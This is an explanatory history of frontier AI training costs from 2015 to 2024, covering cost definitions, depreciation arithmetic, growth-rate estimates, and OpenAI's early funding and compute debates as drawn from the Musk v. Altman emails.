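# How spending on frontier AI training grew from modest budgets in 2015 to plans for hundred-billion-dollar clusters in 2024

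## What is being counted when people speak of AI training costs

The cost of training frontier AI models is what developers spend to produce the most compute-intensive AI systems of their time. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, keeps a table of these costs. It begins in September 2016 with GNMT, a Google translation model whose training used up about $200,000 worth of hardware and energy. It ends in July 2025 with Grok 4, a language model from Elon Musk's xAI, at about $500 million.

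By 2024 leading companies were discussing plans for single computing sites that would cost a hundred billion dollars. The leading AI cluster in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 AI chips and a hardware cost of about $7 billion, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025).

Plans and purchases are easy to confuse, and so are the different costs of a single model. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, cost about $40 million, more than $100 million, or about $800 million, depending on which expenses are included.

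### Training runs, clusters and training compute

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. At the start these numbers are random and the model is useless. A computer works through data in small batches. For each batch, it calculates the model's predictions, measures the error, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. A training run is one continuous run of this process, from random numbers to finished parameters.

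Training consists of arithmetic operations, called FLOP, and the total for the final run is the model's training compute. For language models, multiplying the number of parameters by the number of training tokens (words or pieces of words), and then by six, gives a good estimate. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, so its training compute was about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI's figure is 2.1 × 10^25 for GPT-4 and 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4. Developers now seldom publish these numbers, and many are outside estimates. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* therefore grades its records by confidence. Entries marked "confident" should be right within a factor of 3, and those marked "speculative" within a factor of 30. The database counts a model as frontier if it ranked among the top ten by training compute when it was released.

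Nvidia's A100, a standard training chip of the early 2020s, has a peak speed of 312 trillion operations per second. Chips in large runs reach perhaps 40 percent of their peak, and at that rate one A100 would need more than 5,000 years to train GPT-4. Developers therefore use a cluster of thousands of chips, connected by a network fast enough for them all to work on the same run. Most of the chips are Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) or TPUs, which Google designs itself. The network between the servers makes up roughly a fifth of the cluster's hardware cost.

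### Five different sums

The narrowest measure in common use is the **amortized training cost**, which counts only the part of the hardware's value that the final training run uses up, plus the electricity for that run. The $40 million figure for GPT-4 and the estimates for GNMT and Grok 4 are of this kind.

The **acquisition cost** is the price of buying the whole cluster. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) puts it at $800 million for GPT-4. A company that wants to train at the frontier must raise this much or rent a cluster from someone who has. The GPT-4 figure covers chips, servers and networking but leaves out the building and its power supply, as does the $7 billion for Colossus. An estimate for a whole site, such as Epoch AI's $35 billion in capital costs for the Anthropic-Amazon data center at New Carlisle, may cover more, so a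 chart that combines the two kinds of estimate should note the difference.

**Development cost** also includes the work around the final run. Researchers try out designs on smaller models, some runs fail, and the finished model needs fine-tuning and evaluation. Cottier and colleagues estimated from the records of a few unusually open projects that development takes 1.2 to 4 times as much computing as the final run alone, with a median of 2.2. For GPT-4, the hardware cost of development comes to about $90 million. Salaries and equity made up 29 to 49 percent of the total cost in the four models they studied closely (GPT-3, GPT-4, Meta's OPT-175B and Google's Gemini Ultra). That puts GPT-4 well above $100 million, even though they did not count spending on data.

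A company's **capital expenditure**, or capex, is what it spends in a year on long-lived assets. Meta's capex guidance for 2026 was $125–145 billion, according to *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026), which cites CNBC. The lower end is 250 times the estimated cost of the Grok 4 training run. Capex covers buildings and power equipment as well as chips, and many of the chips will be used for inference (running finished models for users).

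AI developers that rent computing power have little capex but very large bills for it. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Where such a bill pays for rented chips, the chips' owner has already recorded them as capex, so adding the bill to the owner's capex counts the same hardware twice.

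**Commitments**, finally, are money that a company has promised or contracted to spend later. The best-known example is the $500 billion for Project Stargate, the data-center program that OpenAI and its partners announced in January 2025. Companies spend such money in stages over years, and may never spend some of it. The 2024 plans for hundred-billion-dollar clusters were even weaker commitments, since a plan need not involve a contract.

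### From an $800 million cluster to a $40 million run

Cottier and colleagues treat a training cluster as an asset that loses value over time, and count only the value it loses during the training run as a cost. This is how a model trained on $800 million of hardware can have cost $40 million.

AI hardware loses value mainly because better hardware appears. The GPU performance that a dollar buys has grown by about 38 percent a year (0.14 orders of magnitude), so a one-year-old chip is worth about 1/1.38, or 72 percent, of its original price. Breakdowns matter much less. The cluster of 384 A100s that trained the open model BLOOM had one or two failures a week, and the manufacturer's warranty covers defective parts.

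The calculation has two steps. The first finds what the hardware is worth when training begins:

> Start value = acquisition cost ÷ 10^(0.14 × years since the chip became available)

The second finds how much of that value the run consumes:

> Amortized hardware cost ≈ start value per chip × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.14 × ln 10

Chip-hours are the number of chips multiplied by the hours they ran, and 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. The last two factors multiply to 0.32, so the formula charges a run 32 percent of the start value for each full year of use. The exact loss over a year is 28 percent, because the value declines exponentially and the formula treats the decline as linear. The difference is negligible for runs of a few months.

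GPT-4 can serve as an example, using round numbers and assuming it trained on A100s. Nvidia released the A100 in May 2020, and Cottier and colleagues allow 90 days for shipping, so it counts as available from August 2020. Each chip cost about $15,000, or roughly $31,000 with its share of the server and network, so $800 million corresponds to about 26,000 chips. Running at 40 percent of peak speed, they could complete GPT-4's training compute in about eleven weeks. Three months is a reasonable estimate for a real run with interruptions.

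OpenAI finished training in August 2022, so the run would have started around May of that year, about 21 months after the chip became available. Under the model, the hardware's value had fallen by then to $800 million ÷ 10^(0.14 × 1.75), or about $455 million. Three months of use account for a quarter of 32 percent of that value, or $37 million. Electricity, which averages 9 percent of the cost of a frontier run, adds a few million dollars, bringing the total to about $40 million.

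Most of the twentyfold gap therefore arises because the training run was short. The hardware's earlier loss of value accounts for a factor of less than two. By this estimate, the cluster's owner still had hardware worth more than $400 million when GPT-4 was finished, and could use it to train the next model or serve customers.

The depreciation rate is open to question. The A100's price fell from $15,000 in 2020 to $12,500 in 2022, a drop of 17 percent, while the formula implies a drop of nearly half. The choice of rate has a limited effect on the estimates, though, because hardware that holds its value better is worth more when the run starts but loses less during the run, and the two effects partly cancel. Cottier and colleagues found that a rate of 0.10 lowered their estimates by an average of 15 percent and a rate of 0.18 raised them by an average of 10 percent.

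Larger errors come from the inputs, especially the price of the chips and the number of chip-hours. For models trained on GPUs, the 90 percent interval for the amortized cost runs from 0.3 to 4 times the central estimate, or $12 million to $160 million for GPT-4. Estimates of the acquisition cost are more certain, to within a factor of two.

A simpler method multiplies chip-hours by the price of renting the chips from a cloud provider. Its results are about twice as high on average as those of the amortized method, because the rent includes the provider's other costs and its profit. This is one reason published figures for the same model disagree. The few public accounts suggest that the amortized method can underestimate the cost for a developer who rents. Meta's logbook for OPT-175B implies a bill of $1.98 million, compared with a cloud estimate of $1.5 million and an amortized estimate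 of $700,000. For BLOOM, the final run's share of the project grant comes to about $1.2 million, which is between the two estimates and nearer the amortized one.

### How fast the costs have grown

Errors in individual estimates matter less for a trend than for a single figure, provided they do not all drift in one direction over time. Quoted growth rates still differ a good deal because they describe different quantities, samples and years.

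| Quantity | Growth per year | 90% interval | Sample | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amortized cost of the final run | 2.4× | 2.0–2.9× | 41 frontier models, 2016–2023 | Cottier and colleagues |
| The same, without models trained on TPUs | about 3× | 2.4–3.7× | 22 models | Cottier and colleagues |
| Final run at cloud rental prices | 2.5× | 2.1–3.1× | 36 models | Cottier and colleagues |
| Acquisition cost of the training cluster | 2.5× | 2.1–3.0× | 40 estimates | Cottier and colleagues |
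| Hardware cost of leading clusters | 1.9× | 1.8–2.1× | Systems in the top ten by performance when they first ran, 2019–2025 | Pilz and colleagues |

Run costs grew faster than the cost of leading clusters partly because runs got longer. A run that occupies the same machine for more months uses up more of its value. Epoch AI finds that training times for frontier language models have grown about 1.4 times a year since 2020, with a 90 percent interval of 1.3 to 1.5. Multiplying 1.9 by 1.4 gives 2.7, which lies inside the interval for run costs. Pilz and colleagues also cite longer runs, along with the rising cost of research staff, but staff costs cannot explain this difference because the 2.4 figure excludes them.

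Longer runs do not explain why Cottier and colleagues found that acquisition cost, which is also a hardware price, grew 2.5 times a year. The samples probably matter. Cottier and colleagues included only clusters that had trained a frontier model, while Pilz and colleagues ranked AI supercomputers of all kinds. In 2019 the top of that ranking included government machines for scientific research, such as Summit at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which cost about $200 million. Starting from such a high cost lowers the trend's growth rate. The Pilz dataset also covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, so the narrow interval around 1.9 understates the uncertainty.

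Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard last updated on November 5, 2026, now gives a higher growth rate for training costs, 3.5 times a year, without a sample or an interval. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls and national AI capability, gives the period, citing Epoch AI for growth of 2.4 times a year since 2016 and 3.5 times a year since 2020. Both rates refer to the amortized hardware and energy cost of the final run, so the visible difference between them is the starting year.

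Starting in 2020 may raise the rate because it leaves out the years when game-playing systems were among the most expensive to train. OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, cost about $4 million in 2019, twice as much as GPT-3 a few months later. Epoch AI notes that language models caught up with the overall frontier in training compute only around mid-2020. Their compute has grown about fivefold a year since. The very expensive models of 2025 don't seem to be the main reason for the higher rate. Epoch AI's table of run costs extends to Grok 4 and still gives a rate of 2.4, and Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, from September 2025, gave 2.5.

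The 3.5 figure also agrees with a rough check. The cost of training should grow each year by the growth in compute divided by the growth in computing per dollar. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch AI's director, used this reasoning in Fortune (2024) to estimate that costs roughly tripled each year, as compute grew fourfold and efficiency improved 1.3 times. The 2026 dashboard shows compute growing fivefold a year since 2020 and chip performance per dollar growing 1.49 times a year since 2023, which gives about 3.4.

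Small differences in these rates compound quickly. Over five years, growth of 2.4 times a year multiplies a cost by 80, and growth of 3.5 times a year multiplies it by 525. The cost rose 250-fold from GPT-3, at $2 million in May 2020, to Grok 4, at $500 million in July 2025, or a little under threefold a year.

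## 2015 and 2016: small budgets and the belief that ideas mattered most

Training a frontier model in 2016 could cost less than employing a leading researcher for a year. Training Google's translation model GNMT cost about $200,000. OpenAI paid its research director, Ilya Sutskever, $1.9 million that year, according to the tax filings in ProPublica's *Openai Inc*. Another OpenAI scientist, Ian Goodfellow, earned about $808,000.

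OpenAI was then a new nonprofit laboratory in California. More evidence is public about its early years than about its competitors' because one founder, Elon Musk, sued another, Sam Altman, in 2024. The *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects messages from the court papers and OpenAI's own posts. Both sides had reasons to publish some messages and leave out others, and the 2026 trial did not settle whose account is right. PC Gamer's *I read every document in the Musk vs Altman case* notes that the jury decided Musk had sued too late, and that neither the jury nor the judge made findings on the substance.

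### The billion-dollar pledge

In May 2015 Altman, who ran the startup investor Y Combinator, asked Musk whether the firm should start "a Manhattan Project for AI". His plan a month later called for only seven to ten people in a spare building in Mountain View. By November he and Greg Brockman, who became OpenAI's chief technology officer, were planning to raise $100 million. Musk, replying to a draft of the public announcement, wrote that they needed "a much bigger number than $100M to avoid sounding hopeless" next to Google and Facebook. He proposed announcing $1 billion and promised to cover whatever other donors did not provide. OpenAI announced the $1 billion in December.

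The sum was partly a recruiting device. Musk wrote that month that the whole point of the announcement was to attract top talent.

Donations eventually came to about a seventh of the pledge. *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (OpenAI, 2024) puts the total by March 2024 at less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from others. This is consistent with the tax filings, which list $138 million in contributions for 2016 to 2023. Musk put his own contribution at $100 million in a 2023 post on X, but testified in April 2026 that he had given $38 million "in strict monetary terms", according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026). He made his payments between December 2015 and May 2017, according to Ortutay's *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings in trial* (2026). The nonprofit's contributions for 2016 and 2017 total $47 million,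 so Musk probably supplied most of its money in those two years.

Little of this had arrived by the end of 2016. OpenAI took in $13.8 million that year and spent $11.2 million. Its 2016 application for tax exemption also listed a $10 million loan from Altman among its assets, according to ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*. The loan was no longer on its books by December, when OpenAI's liabilities were only $93,000.

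OpenAI's filings do not give a figure for computing, but its spending on computing in 2016 cannot have exceeded about $7 million and was probably much lower. Pay made up $6.7 million of that year's expenses, and the other $4.6 million had to cover everything else, including rent, travel and rented computers. Computers that OpenAI bought would appear partly among its assets, which came to only $2.7 million at the end of the year.

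### Microsoft's discount

OpenAI could use more computing than it paid for because suppliers wanted to be associated with it. In September 2016, Microsoft offered it computing on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, with a list price of $60 million. OpenAI would pay $10 million over three years and would owe any unused part of that amount at the end. In return, it would evaluate Microsoft's software tools and promote Azure to other developers.

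Musk wrote that the terms made him feel "nauseous". He wanted Microsoft to donate spare computing time with no contract and no guarantee on either side. Altman replied that Microsoft had already agreed to drop the promotion clause, and that OpenAI's team wanted more certainty that the capacity would be available. Four days later Musk's chief of staff reported that Microsoft would now do the deal "for a full $50m", with no duty to promote anything, and that either side could leave at any time. He did not explain the figure, but it equals the discount in the first offer, so it may refer to the same computing. Musk agreed on condition that Microsoft did not use the deal in its active messaging, and said that not looking like a marketing tool was worth far more than $50 million.

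This was a lot of computing for the time. At list price, $20 million a year would have paid for about 50 training runs like GNMT's, even though cloud prices were about twice the amortized cost. Yet Musk was willing to risk losing it over the company's image. A few years later, a laboratory head would probably not have taken that risk.

Brockman testified in May 2026 that OpenAI's computing had cost roughly $30 million in 2017, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Spend $50 Billion on Computing in 2026, Brockman Says* (2026). But OpenAI's tax filing for 2017 shows total expenses of $28.7 million, about half of which was pay. Brockman may have been counting computing at list prices rather than the cash OpenAI paid, or including hardware purchases that the filing does not treat as expenses.

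Musk's contacts also helped. In April 2016 he asked Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, whether OpenAI could buy an early unit of a new supercomputer, and Huang promised OpenAI one of the first. This comes from TechYes' *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), an unofficial copy of The Verge's list of trial exhibits.

### Sutskever's case for ideas

The clearest statement of what OpenAI's researchers believed is an email that Sutskever sent to Musk on February 19, 2016. Musk had complained that the field was taking surprisingly long to work out how machines could learn concepts, and he suspected that linking many neural networks together was a key part of the answer.

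Sutskever disagreed, writing that concepts were one problem among several. In his view, machines also could not yet learn well from unlabeled data, apply what they had learned in one task to another, or keep learning over a lifetime, and they were "doing pretty badly with language". He argued that AI was out of reach because "we lack key ideas", and that such ideas came from top people. He called massive clusters "very worth getting" but wrote that "they play a less important role".

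He was not completely sure of this ranking. In a parenthesis he allowed that computers might be too slow as well, "but we can't tell". He was also writing to a donor who had just urged him to find the best people in the world, so an argument for talent was welcome. Still, OpenAI's budget followed the ranking. Its first offers were $175,000 a year plus a small stake in Y Combinator's startups. When Altman heard that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, was about to make large counteroffers, OpenAI raised the founding team's salaries by $100,000 each. By February 2016 Brockman was competing for an engineer who earned $800,000 a year at Facebook, and Musk told him to do whatever it took.

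Researchers also had a technical reason to rank ideas above clusters, which Sutskever explained in June 2017, when he was already changing his mind. Until shortly before then, a large cluster let a laboratory run many experiments side by side but could not make one large experiment run much faster. A researcher with a few good machines could therefore train nearly as large a model as Google could in the same time. Google could test more variations, but Sutskever did not consider that a great advantage. On this account, the 2016 view was a reasonable response to the software of the time, and it weakened once engineers learned to spread one training run across hundreds of chips.

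### DeepMind and the AlphaGo exception

OpenAI's budget was small even for 2016. DeepMind's operating expenses that year were around $250 million, excluding computing, according to a January 2018 email to Musk from Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had moved to Tesla. That was 22 times OpenAI's total spending. Karpathy gave no source, and he was arguing that OpenAI could not keep up with Google, so the figure is best treated as rough. Because it excludes computing, it indicates how much a rich company would already pay for an AI research staff and the organization around it, but not how much DeepMind's training runs cost.

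DeepMind also had the most famous result of the period. In March 2016 its program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. AlphaGo learned partly by playing against itself, so more machines gave it more games to learn from. In a July 2017 email reproduced in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024), Sutskever estimated that DeepMind had rented 5,000 GPUs for AlphaGo from Google Brain, another of Google's AI groups. A DeepMind researcher could normally get about 50. OpenAI had 600 at the time.

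The same email gives a rough idea of what AlphaGo's hardware was worth. Sutskever expected that going from 600 GPUs to 5,000 would cost OpenAI at most $12 million, or about $2,700 for each additional GPU. At that price, 5,000 GPUs would cost nearly $14 million, more than OpenAI spent on everything in 2016. The GPU count for AlphaGo is a competitor's estimate and the price is from a year later, so the true value could easily be half or twice as much. DeepMind also used hardware that Google already owned, so it did not have to raise the money for a cluster.

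AlphaGo depended on a new way of combining neural networks with search as well as on hardware, so it does not refute Sutskever's ranking. But the laboratory used a hundred times the usual hardware for this promising method. Few others could have tried that in 2016, whatever they believed about the value of large clusters.

### Two meanings of caution

In 2015 and 2016, laboratories spent little on each training run and hoped to advance through many modest experiments. "Cautious incrementalism" is a fair description of this approach, as long as it doesn't imply that they went slowly for the sake of safety. OpenAI's founders worried about safety and often wrote about it, but none of the emails in the archive from those years proposes training smaller models or developing AI more slowly, and several urge the opposite.

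Altman opened his first message to Musk, in May 2015, by asking whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought almost certainly not, and concluded that "someone other than Google" should do it first. He promised that the new project would "aggressively" support regulation, but a month later he suggested holding back a planned letter on regulation until the laboratory was under way.

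The founders' proposed safety rules concerned the release of technology. In October 2015, according to TechYes, Altman suggested a Safety Board to act as a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous. On November 20 he proposed bylaws requiring the board's consent before the release of any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity, and researchers' employment contracts would refer to this rule. It would have seriously restricted publishing, but a laboratory could have obeyed it while building as fast as its money allowed. Musk's reply dealt only with the corporate structure. The certificate of incorporation, included in OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), says that the nonprofit will seek to open-source its technology "when applicable", which leaves room to withhold some of it.

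Openness was also the subject of an exchange on January 2, 2016. Demis Hassabis, the head of OpenAI's main rival, DeepMind, wrote to Musk that open-sourcing AI was no cure for the safety problem and that OpenAI's approach was "actually very dangerous". Many copies of the email hide the sender, but Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) prints the name. Hassabis had a commercial interest in the question, but Sutskever accepted much of his argument. Sutskever considered a "hard takeoff", in which an AI system improves very suddenly once it passes some threshold. If safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, he wrote, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous group with an "overwhelming amount of hardware". He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, but that sharing was the right strategy for the time being, partly because it helped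 with recruitment. Musk answered "Yup".

Sutskever's January scenario is consistent with the email he wrote seven weeks later. In February he argued that AI was out of reach because the ideas were missing. The January scenario assumed that the ideas were public, in which case the group to fear would be the one with the most hardware. He proposed controlling who received the ideas and did not mention limiting the size of experiments.

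*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), the best-known technical paper on safety from these years, also barely discusses the pace of AI research. It describes how a learning system could cause accidents. A cleaning robot might knock over a vase because nobody told it that the vase mattered, or cover up a mess because it was rewarded for not seeing any. The researchers, who came from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, proposed experiments on such problems that could be run with the systems of the day. They presented safety as a branch of machine learning research to pursue alongside the others, and did not argue for slowing the field down.

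In the message that prompted Sutskever's February email, Musk guessed that the chance of DeepMind creating "a deep mind" within two or three years was probably above 10 percent. He asked for "a high sense of urgency" and a significant result within six to nine months. Sutskever thought a conventional success was likely in that time, but that a result that changed the field would take longer because it was harder and riskier to attempt.

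Musk's fear of the technology made him want to go faster, because he thought the greatest danger was that DeepMind would build it first. Three days later he wrote to Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be "really bad news". In December 2016 he told colleagues at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that DeepMind was moving very fast and that setting up OpenAI as a nonprofit might have been a mistake: "Sense of urgency is not as high."

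## 2017 to 2019: the case for large computers and the search for money

Before 2017, buying more chips did little to shorten a single training run. Developers usually divided a run by giving each chip a share of the current batch of data. Each chip calculated how the parameters should change to reduce the error on its share, the chips averaged their results over the network, and all of them made the same update before the next batch. A batch of 256 images gave each of eight chips 32 images to work on, but 256 chips would have had one image each and spent much of their time waiting for the network.

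The batch therefore had to grow with the number of chips, but large batches tended to produce less accurate models. Goyal, Dollár and colleagues (2017), in *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD*, showed how to avoid this loss. The team, at Facebook, compared k small batches, processed one after another, with a single batch k times as large:

> After k small steps: new parameters = old parameters − r × (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₖ)
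>
> After one large step: new parameters = old parameters − R × (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₖ) ÷ k

Each g is the gradient for one small batch, which gives the direction and steepness of the change in error. The learning rates r and R set the step sizes. The two results match if R is k times r, so the rule is to raise the learning rate in proportion to the batch size. This assumes the gradients barely change during the k small steps, which is false early in training, when the model changes quickly. The team therefore started with a low learning rate and raised it gradually over the first five passes through the data.

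With this recipe, ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition model, trained in one hour on 256 GPUs instead of 29 hours on eight, and was just as accurate. Accuracy still fell quickly once batches grew beyond about 8,000 images, but researchers soon raised that limit. In November, Akiba, Suzuki and Fukuda (*Extremely Large Minibatch SGD*, 2017) trained the same model in 15 minutes using batches of 32,768 images and 1,024 GPUs. Its accuracy was 74.9 percent, compared with 76.3 percent for Facebook's version.

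The faster run cost hardly any more than the slow one, at about 256 GPU-hours instead of 232, but it needed 32 times as many GPUs. A laboratory that wanted to keep up with its competitors now had to own or rent a much larger cluster, even if the amortized cost of each run stayed the same. It could also use the larger cluster for the full 29 hours to train something about 30 times larger, which raised the cost of the run as well.

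### From 600 GPUs to 5,000

Sutskever described this change to Musk on June 12, 2017, writing that 95 percent of progress came from running big experiments quickly. Laboratories could now combine hundreds of GPUs and CPUs to run an experiment 100 times larger than one machine could handle, in about the same time. He estimated that the smallest cluster a laboratory needed to compete had become 10 to 100 times larger.

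OpenAI's own evidence came from Dota 2, a video game for two teams of five. OpenAI was training a program to play a simpler one-on-one version. Each experiment already used more than 1,000 processor cores, although the neural networks were very small, and adding machines made the program play better. Sutskever expected the full game to need experiments at least ten times as large, and he asked for ten times as many GPUs within two months. Musk replied that they should find "the least expensive way to ensure compute power is not a constraint".

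A month later Sutskever made the general argument that the speed of the available hardware limits which AI breakthroughs are possible, much as the size of a particle accelerator limits what physicists can discover. He wrote that breakthroughs had consistently come from models that took seven to ten days to train, because researchers lose track of longer experiments and use a bigger model when experiments finish sooner.

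He still thought new ideas were needed. The email lists several that were missing, including how a system could use what it knows about one thing to learn another, which had also been on his list in February 2016. But his view of where ideas come from had changed. He wrote that with enough hardware to run the relevant experiments in seven to ten days, "history indicates that the right algorithms will be found".

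His immediate request was to expand from 600 GPUs to 5,000. The hardware would cost $12 million and running it for a year another $5–6 million, together about one and a half times OpenAI's total spending in 2016. He expected hardware spending to grow exponentially after that, but thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the work people do, could "ultimately be built with less than $10B in hardware".

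Sutskever did not explain the $10 billion figure, but the email assumed that AI hardware would become ten times faster every year for the next four to five years, which would have kept the figure low. GPU performance per dollar has grown by only about 38 percent a year, or about fivefold in five years, so developers had to pay for much more of the growth in computing than he expected. His forecasts of results were also too optimistic. For example, he expected robotics to be "completely solved" by 2020.

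On August 11, 2017, OpenAI's program beat some of the world's best Dota players in one-on-one games. That night Musk wrote that it was "time to make the next step for OpenAI". By the end of the month, less than seven weeks after Sutskever had asked for $12 million worth of GPUs, the plans had grown again. Shivon Zilis, a go-between for Musk and OpenAI, noted that Brockman and Sutskever wanted to raise between $200 million and $1 billion at the start, because the data center they needed would alone cost about $100 million.

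### Fifteen systems and a trend

In May 2018, OpenAI's *AI and compute* estimated the training compute of 15 well-known systems, from AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition model, to AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, DeepMind's successors to AlphaGo. It found that the compute used in the largest runs had grown more than 300,000-fold, doubling every 3.4 months. Doubling every two years, the traditional pace of progress in computer chips, would have produced a sevenfold increase over the same period.

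OpenAI had two ways of making these estimates and used both where it could. The first counts the operations in the model. For AlexNet:

> 1.2 million images × 90 passes through the data × 0.75 billion add-multiplies per image × 2 × 3 ≈ 5 × 10^17 FLOP

An add-multiply counts as two operations. The factor of three is there because training includes a backward pass, which works out the shifts in the parameters and takes about twice as much arithmetic as the prediction itself. (Two times three is also the source of the six in the rule for language models.) The second method starts from the hardware and assumes that chips reach a third of their peak speed:

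> 2 GPUs × 1.58 trillion operations per second × 5.5 days × 0.33 ≈ 5 × 10^17 FLOP

Where OpenAI could use both methods, the results were often close, as they are here. It aimed for estimates accurate to within a factor of two or three. For Google's 2016 translation model, it had to guess how much more computing the production version had needed than the version with published details. The ratio was between 10 and 100, so OpenAI multiplied by 32. Even so, a threefold error is less than two doublings, and the whole trend covers about 18 doublings.

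The choice of systems matters more, because OpenAI picked well-known results that had used a lot of computing for their time, and the last two in the series were exceptional. If the computing used in the largest runs had kept doubling every 3.4 months after AlphaGo Zero appeared in October 2017, GPT-3 would have used about 550 times as much as AlphaGo Zero in May 2020. Alex Lyzhov calculated in 2021 that GPT-3 had used only 1.5 times as much, and argued that growth had stalled.

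In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), Sevilla, Heim and colleagues tried to explain both results with a dataset of 123 systems. They concluded that two groups of models had been growing side by side. Ordinary models had followed one trend since about 2010. In late 2015, starting with AlphaGo, large companies began to train a few models that used roughly 100 times as much computing as the others.

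| Analysis | Systems | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15 | 2012–2018 | 3.4 months |
| Lyzhov | OpenAI's 15 and 7 later ones | 2018–2020 | more than 2 years |
| Sevilla and colleagues, ordinary models | 72 | 2010–2022 | 5.7 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues, large models | 16 | 2015–2022 | 9.9 months |

On this reading, OpenAI's line was too steep because it began among the ordinary models and ended among the large ones, while Lyzhov's was too flat because it began with an unusually large model. The arithmetic in *AI and compute* was sound, since the larger dataset gives a doubling time of 3.7 months for OpenAI's period alone if all models are treated as one group. But the pace did not last, as some analysts had predicted, citing cost.

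The division into two groups is open to doubt. Sevilla and colleagues chose the large models by intuition, justified the choice afterwards with a statistical threshold, and say they are not confident in the distinction. A single trend that slowed after 2017 would also fit the data. The overall doubling time of about six months is more certain, because it barely changes when the large models are left out. It also agrees with later data from Epoch AI, which reported in September 2025 that the training compute of notable models had grown by a factor of 4.4 a year since 2010.

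OpenAI attributed the trend mainly to researchers, who kept finding ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. Better chips had also helped. OpenAI estimated that the hardware behind the largest runs still cost only single-digit millions of dollars to buy. The world was spending about $1 trillion a year on computer hardware, so a company with a good enough reason could spend far more on training.

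### Karpathy and Sutton on the value of scale

In the January 2018 email in which he estimated DeepMind's budget, Andrej Karpathy told Musk that computing power would be necessary for AGI and "possibly even sufficient". He wrote that the core algorithms had hardly changed since the 1990s and that progress came mainly from computing, data and infrastructure. Any laboratory could quickly copy a new algorithm from a published paper, but few could run it at scale, so a small laboratory that published its work might just be helping Google for free.

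This was almost the opposite of what Sutskever had told Musk two years earlier. Karpathy recommended that OpenAI attach itself to Tesla and use the carmaker as its "cash cow". He worked for Tesla, which would have gained from this, but that does not make his argument about copying wrong.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training systems by trial and error), made a broader case in March 2019 in a short essay, *The Bitter Lesson*, which looked back over 70 years of AI research. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers had tried to build their own understanding of the subject into their programs. This was satisfying and helped at first, but eventually held the programs back. Each time, general methods that could use ever more computing power, chiefly search and learning, overtook these programs.

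The essay became a standard reference for people who favored large training runs, although it supports them only in part. Sutton argues that methods that can use more computing improve as chips get cheaper, even on a constant budget. He advises researchers on which methods to choose, but says little about whether a laboratory should spend a hundred times more this year. Researchers also had to invent search and learning before anyone could scale them up.

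*AI and compute* contains a good counterexample to the strong form of Karpathy's view. An appendix lists important results that needed little computing, including the transformer, the neural network design that Google researchers published in June 2017 and that GPT-3 and its successors use. OpenAI estimated that training it took about 8 × 10^18 FLOP, roughly 1/20,000 of what AlphaGo Zero took. The most valuable idea of the period thus took little computing to test, though laboratories later spent enormous sums to get the most out of it.

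### The failed talks with Musk

If Karpathy was right, OpenAI needed far more money than its donors were giving. Its leaders had already reached that conclusion in the summer of 2017. After a meeting on July 13, Brockman reported that Musk thought a nonprofit had been the right structure early on but "may not be the right one now", and said that he and Sutskever agreed. A week later Brockman proposed turning OpenAI into a for-profit company for AI research and hardware, starting in 2018. His plan listed a government project as a third stage, with question marks for the date.

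The talks failed over control. Musk wanted more than half the equity and wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company". On September 20, Sutskever and Brockman told him that this could leave him with absolute power over AGI, even though OpenAI's purpose was to prevent an "AGI dictatorship". They also asked Altman why the CEO title mattered so much to him. Musk replied nine minutes later that the discussions were over and that he would not fund OpenAI until they had firmly committed to staying.

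They agreed to keep the nonprofit, but did not know how to pay for it. According to notes that Zilis sent Musk two days later, Brockman and Sutskever believed a determined effort could raise hundreds of millions of dollars in donations. Altman was sure of only tens of millions.

The emails that OpenAI chose to publish support its account of these events, but evidence from the trial is less favorable to it. In a November 2017 journal entry described in The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*, Brockman acknowledged that OpenAI could not credibly claim to be committed to a nonprofit structure if it was going to become a for-profit benefit corporation a few months later.

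OpenAI also considered an initial coin offering, a public sale of digital tokens. Zilis later described the plan as an "instrument to purchase compute in advance". In January 2018 Altman told Musk that members of the safety team had many concerns about it, and Musk refused to support it because he expected "a massive loss of credibility". OpenAI had dropped the plan by late March.

Musk thought the only ways forward were a major expansion of OpenAI or a major expansion of Tesla's AI work. According to OpenAI, he proposed making the laboratory part of Tesla, with an immediate budget of $1 billion that would then grow exponentially. The team did not want to work at Tesla, and Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018.

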